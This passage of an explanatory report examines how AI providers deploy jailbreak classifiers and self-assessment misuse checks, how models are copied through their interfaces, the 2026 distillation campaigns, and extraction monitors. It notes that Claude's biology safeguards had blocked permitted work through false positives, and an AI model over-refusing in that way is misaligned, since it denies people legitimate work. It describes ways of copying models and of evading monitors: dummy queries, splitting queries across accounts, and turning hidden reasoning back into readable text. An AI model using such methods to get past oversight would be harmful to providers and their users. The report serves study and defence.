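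| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate in the first row, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but the third system also had none in its official test, and outside experts later found some in it with automated tools and considerable effort.

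Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% refusal rate in the table for the older design, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% is the share of all requests that the system flagged during a month-long trial, including any that were dangerous. The false positive rate can't be much higher than that, but the figure doesn't show how many refusals were correct. If one request in 10,000 were hostile, at most 100 of the 500 refusals per million requests could be correct.

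OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second, which takes more compute, then looks for actual danger.

Anthropic has continued to adjust its classifiers since then. Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That figure covers only one known technique. In August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% because of false positives. The model still refuses work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for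 medicine or weapons.

The company also has the model check for misuse. After each answer, a short instruction prompts Claude to assess the conversation and record the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 the check flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide which conversations to read first. The comparison also can't count misuse that the stronger classifier missed, though self-assessment has uncovered some large-scale misuse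 that Anthropic's other methods didn't identify.

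## How can a model be copied through its interface, and does this happen?

Classifiers like Anthropic's stop people from getting dangerous answers out of a language model, but harmless answers can also be valuable to a rival developer. The rival could ask for 10,000 well-explained solutions to programming problems and use them to help train a competing model.

People who copy a model through its interface may try to recover its parameters or imitate its behaviour. Recovering the parameters means working out the numbers inside the model, or other numbers that produce the same output for every input. Imitating the behaviour means training a different model to do as well on the tasks the copier cares about. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) use "fidelity" for how closely a copy matches the original on every input and "accuracy" for how well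 the copy does on a particular task.

### Three answers for three unknowns

Logistic regression is a simple kind of classifier. It multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a confidence c between 0 and 1. With two features,

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)).

Rearranging this gives

ln(c / (1 − c)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂, and the service returned c, so the only unknowns are w₁, w₂ and b. Each answer provides one equation, and three well-chosen queries are enough:

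| Input (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | ln(c / (1 − c)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

The weights are therefore 2 and −1, and the constant is 0.5. The attacker now has the whole model and no longer needs to pay for queries.

Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, and random inputs almost always work. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and a larger one with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

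They also copied two decision trees on a service called BigML. A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests on its features until it reaches an endpoint, which has its own confidence value. An attacker can find where the tree splits by changing one feature at a time and noting where the confidence value changes. Copying the larger tree took 4,013 queries, which would have cost about $0.40 to $20 at BigML's prices at the time.

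A service that returns only a label reveals less per query. The attacker can take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly test the midpoint between them, which locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance after ten queries. Two such points fix the boundary of the two-feature model, so the attack takes about 20 queries instead of three. The attacker can't recover the confidence values, because doubling w₁, w₂ and b leaves every label unchanged. With only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, but their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space.

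### One layer of a language model

Researchers have extended parameter recovery to small neural networks, but those methods don't work on modern language models. They require tiny numerical changes to the input, and a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also have far more weights, and parts that are more complicated. Carlini and colleagues instead recovered only the last layer of a language model.

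That layer turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the largest version of Llama tested, it turns 8,192 internal numbers into 32,000 scores. The scores therefore can't all vary independently, and the pattern in them reveals how many internal numbers there are.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and three prompts produce these scores:

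| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

If a model's scores for prompt C are three times those for prompt A plus twice those for prompt B, and every further prompt also gives a mixture of the scores for A and B, the model has only two internal numbers. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until new sets of scores are mixtures of earlier ones, then counts the independent sets. The count was within one of the true number for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only 757 of its internal numbers.

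The same answers reveal the weights of the last layer, but only up to an invertible linear transformation. A model could apply such a transformation to the last layer's inputs and reverse it in that layer's weights without changing any output, so no set of queries can distinguish the two versions.

Commercial services don't return a score for every token, but in early 2024 some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use the bonus to push a few tokens at a time to the top, read their probabilities and then subtract the bonus.

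Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they spent under $200 to measure only the number of internal values, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and helped confirm the results, and the researchers deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

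The last layer of that large Llama model has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, so an attacker who had only that layer couldn't run the model. But the number of internal values gives a clue to a model's overall size, which many companies keep secret.

### Training a student on the answers

Someone who wants only the behaviour can send the target model a large number of prompts, save its answers f(x), and train a student model with weights θₛ to reproduce them:

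minimise over θₛ the average of L(θₛ, x, f(x)).

The copier trains a student model in the ordinary way, but with the target's answers in place of correct labels. The student can differ from the target in size and design. It learns only from the kinds of prompt the copier sent, and it can pick up the target's mistakes along with its skills.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and copying somebody else's model can also be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying embedding models, which convert text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The embeddings needed for training cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the researchers put the cost of copying at under $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy, probably because it was built on a variant of BERT, the same kind of model the researchers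 used for their copy.

A language model's reasoning is especially valuable for training. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A student trained on those steps can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself, so providers often hide the full reasoning from customers. A copier can also have the target score the student's own answers, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

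### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported large-scale attempts to distil their models. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Just Security reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had seen such attacks become more common over the preceding year. OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

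Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, it reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 |
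| Moonshot AI | February | not given | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

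The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. They count what Anthropic attributed to each company's campaign, and not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

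Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs got around this through proxy services, which resell access using networks of accounts opened with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. In the February cases, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write down the reasoning behind them.

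Another method exploited the way services store hidden reasoning. Claude's interface returns a coded reference to the reasoning so the model can continue that reasoning later in the same conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, put them into new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into readable text.

OpenAI reported a very similar attack on 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model transcribe it. OpenAI's system decrypted the text, so they didn't have to break the encryption. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached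 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations.

A lab can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Those conversations came from real users asking ordinary questions, so even a complete record of SenseTime's own queries would not include them.

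The US government made the broadest accusation on 8 September. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also recommend countermeasures, including giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers.

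### Who sent the queries?

A provider can see how many requests an account sends and what they contain, but tracing the account to a company takes further evidence. Anthropic says it used IP addresses, request metadata and details of the computers involved, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same actors. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

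The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of that traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The switch is weak evidence by itself, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model on its first day. A match with named researchers is much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records.

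Proxy services make mistakes more likely. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's traffic doesn't necessarily belong to one company. In the same September report, Anthropic lists domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating-app business, which other companies can look for in their own records, but it gives none for the distillation cases.

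OpenAI released even less. It says that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it isn't clear whether all the activity was connected. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's post contains no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI told the outlet it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Secrecy can be justified, because a copier who learns how a provider identified one set of accounts can disguise the next, but it leaves readers relying on OpenAI's word. Anthropic's account of the same technique lends some support to OpenAI's, though the two may not be fully independent, since AI companies share information about these attacks.

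The government advisory lists the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot supposedly copied, without saying how the agencies know. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give can't be right. Their list for Moonshot also needs explaining, because it includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and use.

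All the accusers have something to gain from being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they name, some of which offer similar models free or at much lower prices. Anthropic also supports US limits on chip exports to China, and argues in its February disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them. The US government regards Chinese AI as a strategic threat. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that every American model Chinese developers distil gives them a lasting gain, at a time when AI may begin to speed up its own development. The accusations may still be true, and only the providers have the traffic records, but these interests are a reason to want evidence that others can examine.

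China's government has rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to Chan (2026) in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, the state-run Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Chinese companies used distillation on other companies' models without permission. The government also has an interest in the dispute because it presents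 these companies' success as proof of self-reliance.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, gave a more specific reply in July, after a White House adviser accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

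The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller role, because developers can add a competitor's answers late in training. Fable 5 had also been available before Anthropic withdrew it, and it returned in July. The agencies nevertheless repeated in September that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's report that month doesn't clearly support them. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a model of the same class, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards.

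### How much does distillation explain?

Even if every attribution is correct, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges improved a model. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The AI experts Shen cites say US officials haven't justified their claims about K3, and some point to its technical innovations as another explanation.

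Both sides can find the numbers persuasive, as a rough calculation shows. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February contain about 300 million. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as many. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens, equal to 2% of the amount used to train V3. The companies therefore had to find most of their training text elsewhere, and they also needed their own chips, engineers and model designs.

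A token of expert reasoning can be far more useful than a token of ordinary web text. Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text, then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it to solve problems, write code and use tools. Distilled answers matter most in this later stage, and the campaigns concentrated on these skills. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but gives no figures.

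The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. An outside researcher could run a similar test with an open model and a similar set of answers, which would at least show how large the effect can be.

White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in an April memo that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The copies can still sell well if they are nearly as good and much cheaper.

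### Theft, or a broken contract?

American officials have described distillation as technology theft, and one called Moonshot's alleged campaign "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". The experts who objected in July replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. China's commerce ministry also says the US accusations have no legal basis.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say the campaigns violated their terms of service, and the NSA, CISA and FBI also refer to violations of the companies' terms of use. A company can break a contract like this without stealing anything. Whether a court would enforce the terms against a company in China is a separate question from whether the copying took place.

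Some of the alleged conduct would be wrong whatever the legal status of a model's answers. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud, although Anthropic attributes this mainly to the proxy services, not the labs. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their own customers' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company data. If so, those customers also have grounds for complaint, because many had chosen a Chinese model and had no way of knowing that an American company would receive what they typed.

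## How does a monitor detect extraction from one stream of queries?

A provider can rarely recognise copying from a single query, because a request for help with a programming problem looks the same whether a student or a competitor sends it. But copying a model takes many queries, and the copier chooses them to learn as much as possible, while ordinary customers ask about whatever they need. An extraction monitor therefore examines many queries together, usually all those from one account, for signs that they were chosen to copy the model. Blacklight and similar detectors are unsuitable for this because they detect near-copies of one image.

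### Estimating what a customer has learned

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017), cited in the 2018 appendix, proposed that the provider imitate an attacker. The provider's monitor trains a copy of the model on each customer's queries and the answers they received, then measures how good the copy is. Kesarwani and colleagues designed it for decision trees, like those Tramèr and colleagues had copied from BigML.

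The measurement uses entropy, which describes how mixed a set of labelled examples is. If a share pᵢ of the examples in a set S has label i, then

Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when all the examples have the same label, and 1 when they are split evenly between two labels. A tree T divides S among its endpoints, and a good tree leaves each endpoint with examples that mostly share a label. The information gain is the resulting fall in entropy,

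IG(S, T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (|Sₗ| / |S|) · Entropy(Sₗ),

where Sₗ is the group of examples that reaches endpoint l. The customer's "extraction status" is the gain from the monitor's copy as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree.

Suppose the owner supplies eight loan applications, four approved and four refused, so the entropy is 1. The owner's tree separates them perfectly and has a gain of 1. The tree trained on a customer's queries divides them into two groups of four, one with three approvals and one refusal, the other with three refusals and one approval. Each group has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19 and the extraction status is 19%. This copy classifies six of the eight applications correctly, but guessing would get about four right. The monitor sends a warning when a customer's extraction status exceeds a limit chosen by the owner.

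Kesarwani and colleagues also offer a method that needs less computation than retraining trees for every customer. For each endpoint of the owner's tree, the monitor records the range of values that the customer's queries have covered. If an endpoint takes in ages from 20 to 60 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, and the customer's queries there span ages 30 to 50 and incomes 20,000 to 70,000, the customer has covered a quarter of it. This works because each endpoint of a decision tree covers a box of values, so anyone who knows that two opposite corners belong to it knows that everything between them does too. The monitor can also combine the ranges of several customers. In one test with ten simulated attackers, after 1,000 queries each, it reported an extraction status of 28% for one attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five.

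A neural network has no endpoints to cover, and Kesarwani and colleagues left such models to later work. They also tested only attackers' queries. A legitimate customer who asks many varied questions also learns a lot about the model and would get a high score. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) raise this objection in *PRADA* and point out that nobody had measured the false alarm rate.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

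PRADA, the monitor that Juuti and colleagues built, makes no attempt to measure learning. It looks only at how far apart a customer's queries are:

1. When a query arrives, the monitor notes which label the model gives it and finds the closest earlier query with the same label. For images, it uses the straight-line distance.
2. It adds that smallest distance to a list.
3. If the distance is large enough, it also stores the query for later comparisons. Skipping close neighbours saves memory.
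4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, it sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. If they depart too far from one, it raises an alarm.

The distance between two random points in a bounded space is close to normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary queries to follow much the same pattern. The extraction attacks of the time departed from it because an attacker typically started with a few genuine pictures and made new ones by changing each by a fixed amount, much as the fast gradient sign method does. Many of the smallest distances were then nearly identical, which produces a spike in the distribution.

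The Shapiro–Wilk test measures the departure. It sorts the n distances from smallest, x₍₁₎, to largest, x₍ₙ₎, and calculates

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average and the constants aᵢ come from the values that a sorted sample from a normal distribution would be expected to have. W is at most 1, and a low value means a poor fit. Take five distances of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, which are spread evenly around their average. W is 0.99. For 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10, where four queries were made with the same step, W is 0.55. PRADA's limit for a classifier of handwritten digits was 0.96, so the second list would raise an alarm if it were long enough to test.

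In the test on digits, PRADA detected all three attacks with no false positives. Two of the attacks began with 100 genuine images, and PRADA detected them within 40 queries of their first artificial query. The third attack, by Tramèr and colleagues, began with random images and changed its method after 5,000 queries. PRADA detected it after 5,560 queries, when the attacker had still learned little.

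PRADA did worse on road signs. With the limit at 0.87, it again had no false positives but missed one of four attacks, which used such large steps that the distances looked natural. A limit of 0.94 caught that attack but produced many false positives on sequences of photographs taken while approaching a sign, which is what a car would send. Juuti and colleagues left those sequences out of the 0.1% false positive rate they give for that limit, and say that PRADA perhaps can't be used reliably everywhere. The abstract's claim that PRADA detects all earlier attacks with no false positives is true only because the missed attack was introduced in the paper itself.

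An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take three to ten dummies per attack query, for example 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 attack queries. They calculated the distances the dummies would need but didn't make the images, and several simple ways of making such images failed, so the real number could be higher. An attacker can also divide the queries among accounts, since PRADA checks each client separately.

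### Similar pairs and unfamiliar images

SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account and raises an alarm when there are too many. Like the 2019 detector of adversarial probing, it uses a network trained to recognise when two images are alike. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026), Zhang, Chen and Wagner reported false positives on fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts and found that attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. The extra accounts make an attack more expensive but don't prevent it, and the added expense depends on the price of an account.

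PRADA and SEAT both look for signs of artificial queries. An attacker can avoid these signs by sending unrelated photographs from the web, which *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls the most potent kind of attack. The paper's monitor, VarDetect, compares a customer's queries with the data the model was made for.

VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. Pal and colleagues train it, without examples of real attacks, to place the owner's images and noisy versions of them in different regions of the compressed space. The monitor keeps each customer's last 100 queries and measures how far they lie, as a group, from the training images. *FDINet* (2023) similarly measures the gap between the features of a customer's queries and those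 of the training data.

VarDetect's accuracy depends on the limit. At 0.25, it flagged every attack in the main tests and no customer whose images were like the training data. But on two of the three tasks it also flagged harmless customers who sent categories missing from the training data, such as a new type of road sign. At 0.5, it stopped flagging these customers and still caught the attacks. At 1.0, it missed the attacker with unrelated photographs on two tasks.

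Pal and colleagues also measured how accurate the attacker's copy was by the time the monitor blocked the account, which most studies leave out. The table gives this accuracy for an attacker with a budget of 100,000 queries.

| Task | Attacker's images | No monitor | Blocked by VarDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Unrelated photographs | 81.1% | 12.2% |
| Clothing | Altered genuine images | 84.7% | 75.5% |
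| Road signs | Unrelated photographs | 94.0% | 6.7% |
| Road signs | Altered genuine images | 90.4% | 54.1% |

The attacker with altered clothing images lost only nine points. VarDetect raised an alarm, but too late to matter much, probably because a copy can learn most of such a simple task from a few genuine images. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, makes the general point that detection can't protect a model on its own.

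Pal and colleagues claim that VarDetect also withstands attackers who know about it. One attacker mixed the attack with innocent queries. When 15% of the queries belonged to the attack, the monitor caught all but one case at a limit of 0.25. At 5%, it missed attacks on the clothing classifier, so an attacker willing to send 20 times as many queries could get through. Another attacker had the autoencoder's weights and used gradients to make digit images look ordinary to it. This failed at all five step sizes tried, with up to 5,000 steps. A stronger attack might succeed, since this one only repeated the fast gradient sign method.

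### Comparing a window with past traffic

Extraction is harder to detect when the target is a language model, because people legitimately ask language models about almost anything. The attacks in the study by Liu and colleagues use sentences from Wikipedia, reading-comprehension questions and questions about medicine, none of which is suspicious by itself. Their detector therefore tests whether a window of 1,500 queries, taken as a whole, could plausibly have come from the service's past traffic, and doesn't score queries individually. The window can hold one account's queries or a stretch of traffic from many accounts.

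A small, publicly available network first converts each query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then compares the two collections by their maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. VarDetect uses the same measure on its compressed images. For m past queries X and n incoming queries Y, the squared discrepancy is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

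The similarity k equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both collections come from the same source, a query is about as similar to the other collection as to its own, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the past traffic consists of two queries with a similarity of 0.5.

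| Incoming window | Similarity within the window | Average similarity to past queries | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Two encyclopaedia sentences | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.0 |

The second window stands out because its queries resemble each other and don't resemble the past ones.

Setting the alarm limit requires no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of windows from past harmless traffic, calculated the discrepancy between the windows in each pair, and set the limit at the 95th percentile of those values. For a new window, the detector averages its discrepancy from 20 samples of past traffic and raises an alarm if the average is over the limit.

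The reported false positive rate is 0.3%, lower than the 5% or so expected from a limit at the 95th percentile. The averaging seems to account for the difference, because the limit comes from single comparisons, which vary more by chance than an average of 20 does. When Liu and colleagues compared each window with only one sample, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

### The comparison on fourteen pairs

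Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query collections, each with one source of attack queries and one of normal queries. They adapted six older methods to the same task, using the same embeddings and setting the detection thresholds on harmless traffic. The table shows four of the seven methods. Its last three columns give the share of windows each method flagged when attack queries made up 5%, 10% or all of the window.

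| Method | False positives | 5% attack | 10% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for that traffic's usual spread. It caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries, but it also flagged one harmless window in seven. The MMD detector can also be made more sensitive by accepting some false positives. On five of the pairs, lowering its limit from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection of windows with 5% attack queries from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false positives from zero to 1.6%.

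A version of PRADA close to the original did even worse, flagging 51.6% of harmless streams and 49.0% of attacks, which is no better than chance. The comparison shows that a method that worked on pictures of digits can fail completely on text, but it isn't a fair test of PRADA as an image monitor.

At 5%, a window contains 75 attack queries among 1,425 harmless ones. These are so hard to find because, if a share ρ of the window comes from the attack and the rest resembles past traffic, the expected squared MMD is only ρ² times its value for a pure attack. That is a hundredth of the pure-attack value at 10% and a four-hundredth at 5%. A larger window helps because the score varies less by chance when there are more queries. With windows of 100 queries, the detection rate at 5% on the same five pairs was only 1.2%.

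The average of 59% also covers widely varying detection rates. Detection at 5% was 100% for an attack that put each question inside a fixed template, and 4% for two attacks that used Wikipedia text against question-answering models. Even at 4%, a copier can't count on escaping. Collecting 15,000 answers at 75 per window takes 200 windows, which would produce about eight alarms if each had a 4% chance of raising one. At the overall false positive rate of 0.3%, 200 harmless windows would produce fewer than one alarm on average. The detector judges each window separately, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding up evidence across windows as a next step.

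Liu and colleagues also attacked a film-review classifier using two ways of choosing queries that look more like normal traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other. It stayed at 100% when they made up at least 10%. With both methods, the copy's accuracy dropped from 76% to 67%. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task and two fairly simple strategies, and Liu and colleagues don't present the detector as a complete defence against adaptive attackers.

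Contaminated calibration data did more damage. When 1% of the supposedly harmless past traffic came from the attacker, the detection rate for windows with 5% hostile queries fell by about half, to 31%. When the attacker's share of the past traffic was 5%, the detector flagged only 0.3% of those windows but 62.7% of harmless ones, because the past traffic now matched the hostile windows instead of the harmless ones. A provider whose model has been copied for months without its noticing may have no clean traffic for calibration.

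### Customers who look like copiers

The 0.3% false positive rate was measured on harmless windows that closely resemble the calibration data. Liu and colleagues split each collection of normal queries, such as film reviews or news stories, using 80% for calibration and drawing the harmless test windows from the remaining 20%, so the two parts differ only by chance. A real customer's queries aren't a random sample of everyone's. For example, a law firm may ask mostly about contracts, and a window of its queries could differ from the service's general traffic as much as an attack does.

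Legitimate bulk users are the hardest case, and the benchmark includes none. A shop might send 100,000 product reviews to be sorted, each with the same instruction before it. A researcher might test a model on a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, also in a fixed template. The attack that the detector caught every time sends the same kind of questions in the same kind of template, so it is hard to see how a monitor that reads only the queries could tell the researcher from the attacker. PRADA's trouble with a car approaching a sign and VarDetect's trouble with new types of sign are milder versions of the same problem.

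A provider could compare each customer's queries with that customer's own past queries instead of with everyone's. But new accounts have no past queries, and a copier who starts on the first day would supply the calibration data. The provider could also ask large customers what they are doing, or use information that Liu and colleagues left out, such as request timing and account details. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a service with 100 million requests a day would fill about 67,000 windows and get some 200 false alarms daily, so it would need a way to check them that takes little effort.

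The attack queries in the benchmark also differ from those in the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026. They come from published research attacks, most of which copy models for narrow jobs such as classifying reviews. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test multi-turn conversations, tool use or a full range of languages. Alibaba's alleged campaign put the same instruction in every request, which might be easy to detect in a window of embeddings. The requests that Moonshot is said to have forwarded from its own customers would be much harder to detect, because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons.

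A monitor that checks accounts individually also needs enough queries from each one. At the peak Anthropic reported for Alibaba, the average account sent about 850 requests a day and would have filled a 1,500-query window in less than two days. The suspicious users that OpenAI first counted in July averaged four prompts each, too few for any of these monitors to assess an individual account.

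## Can copying spread over many accounts be detected?

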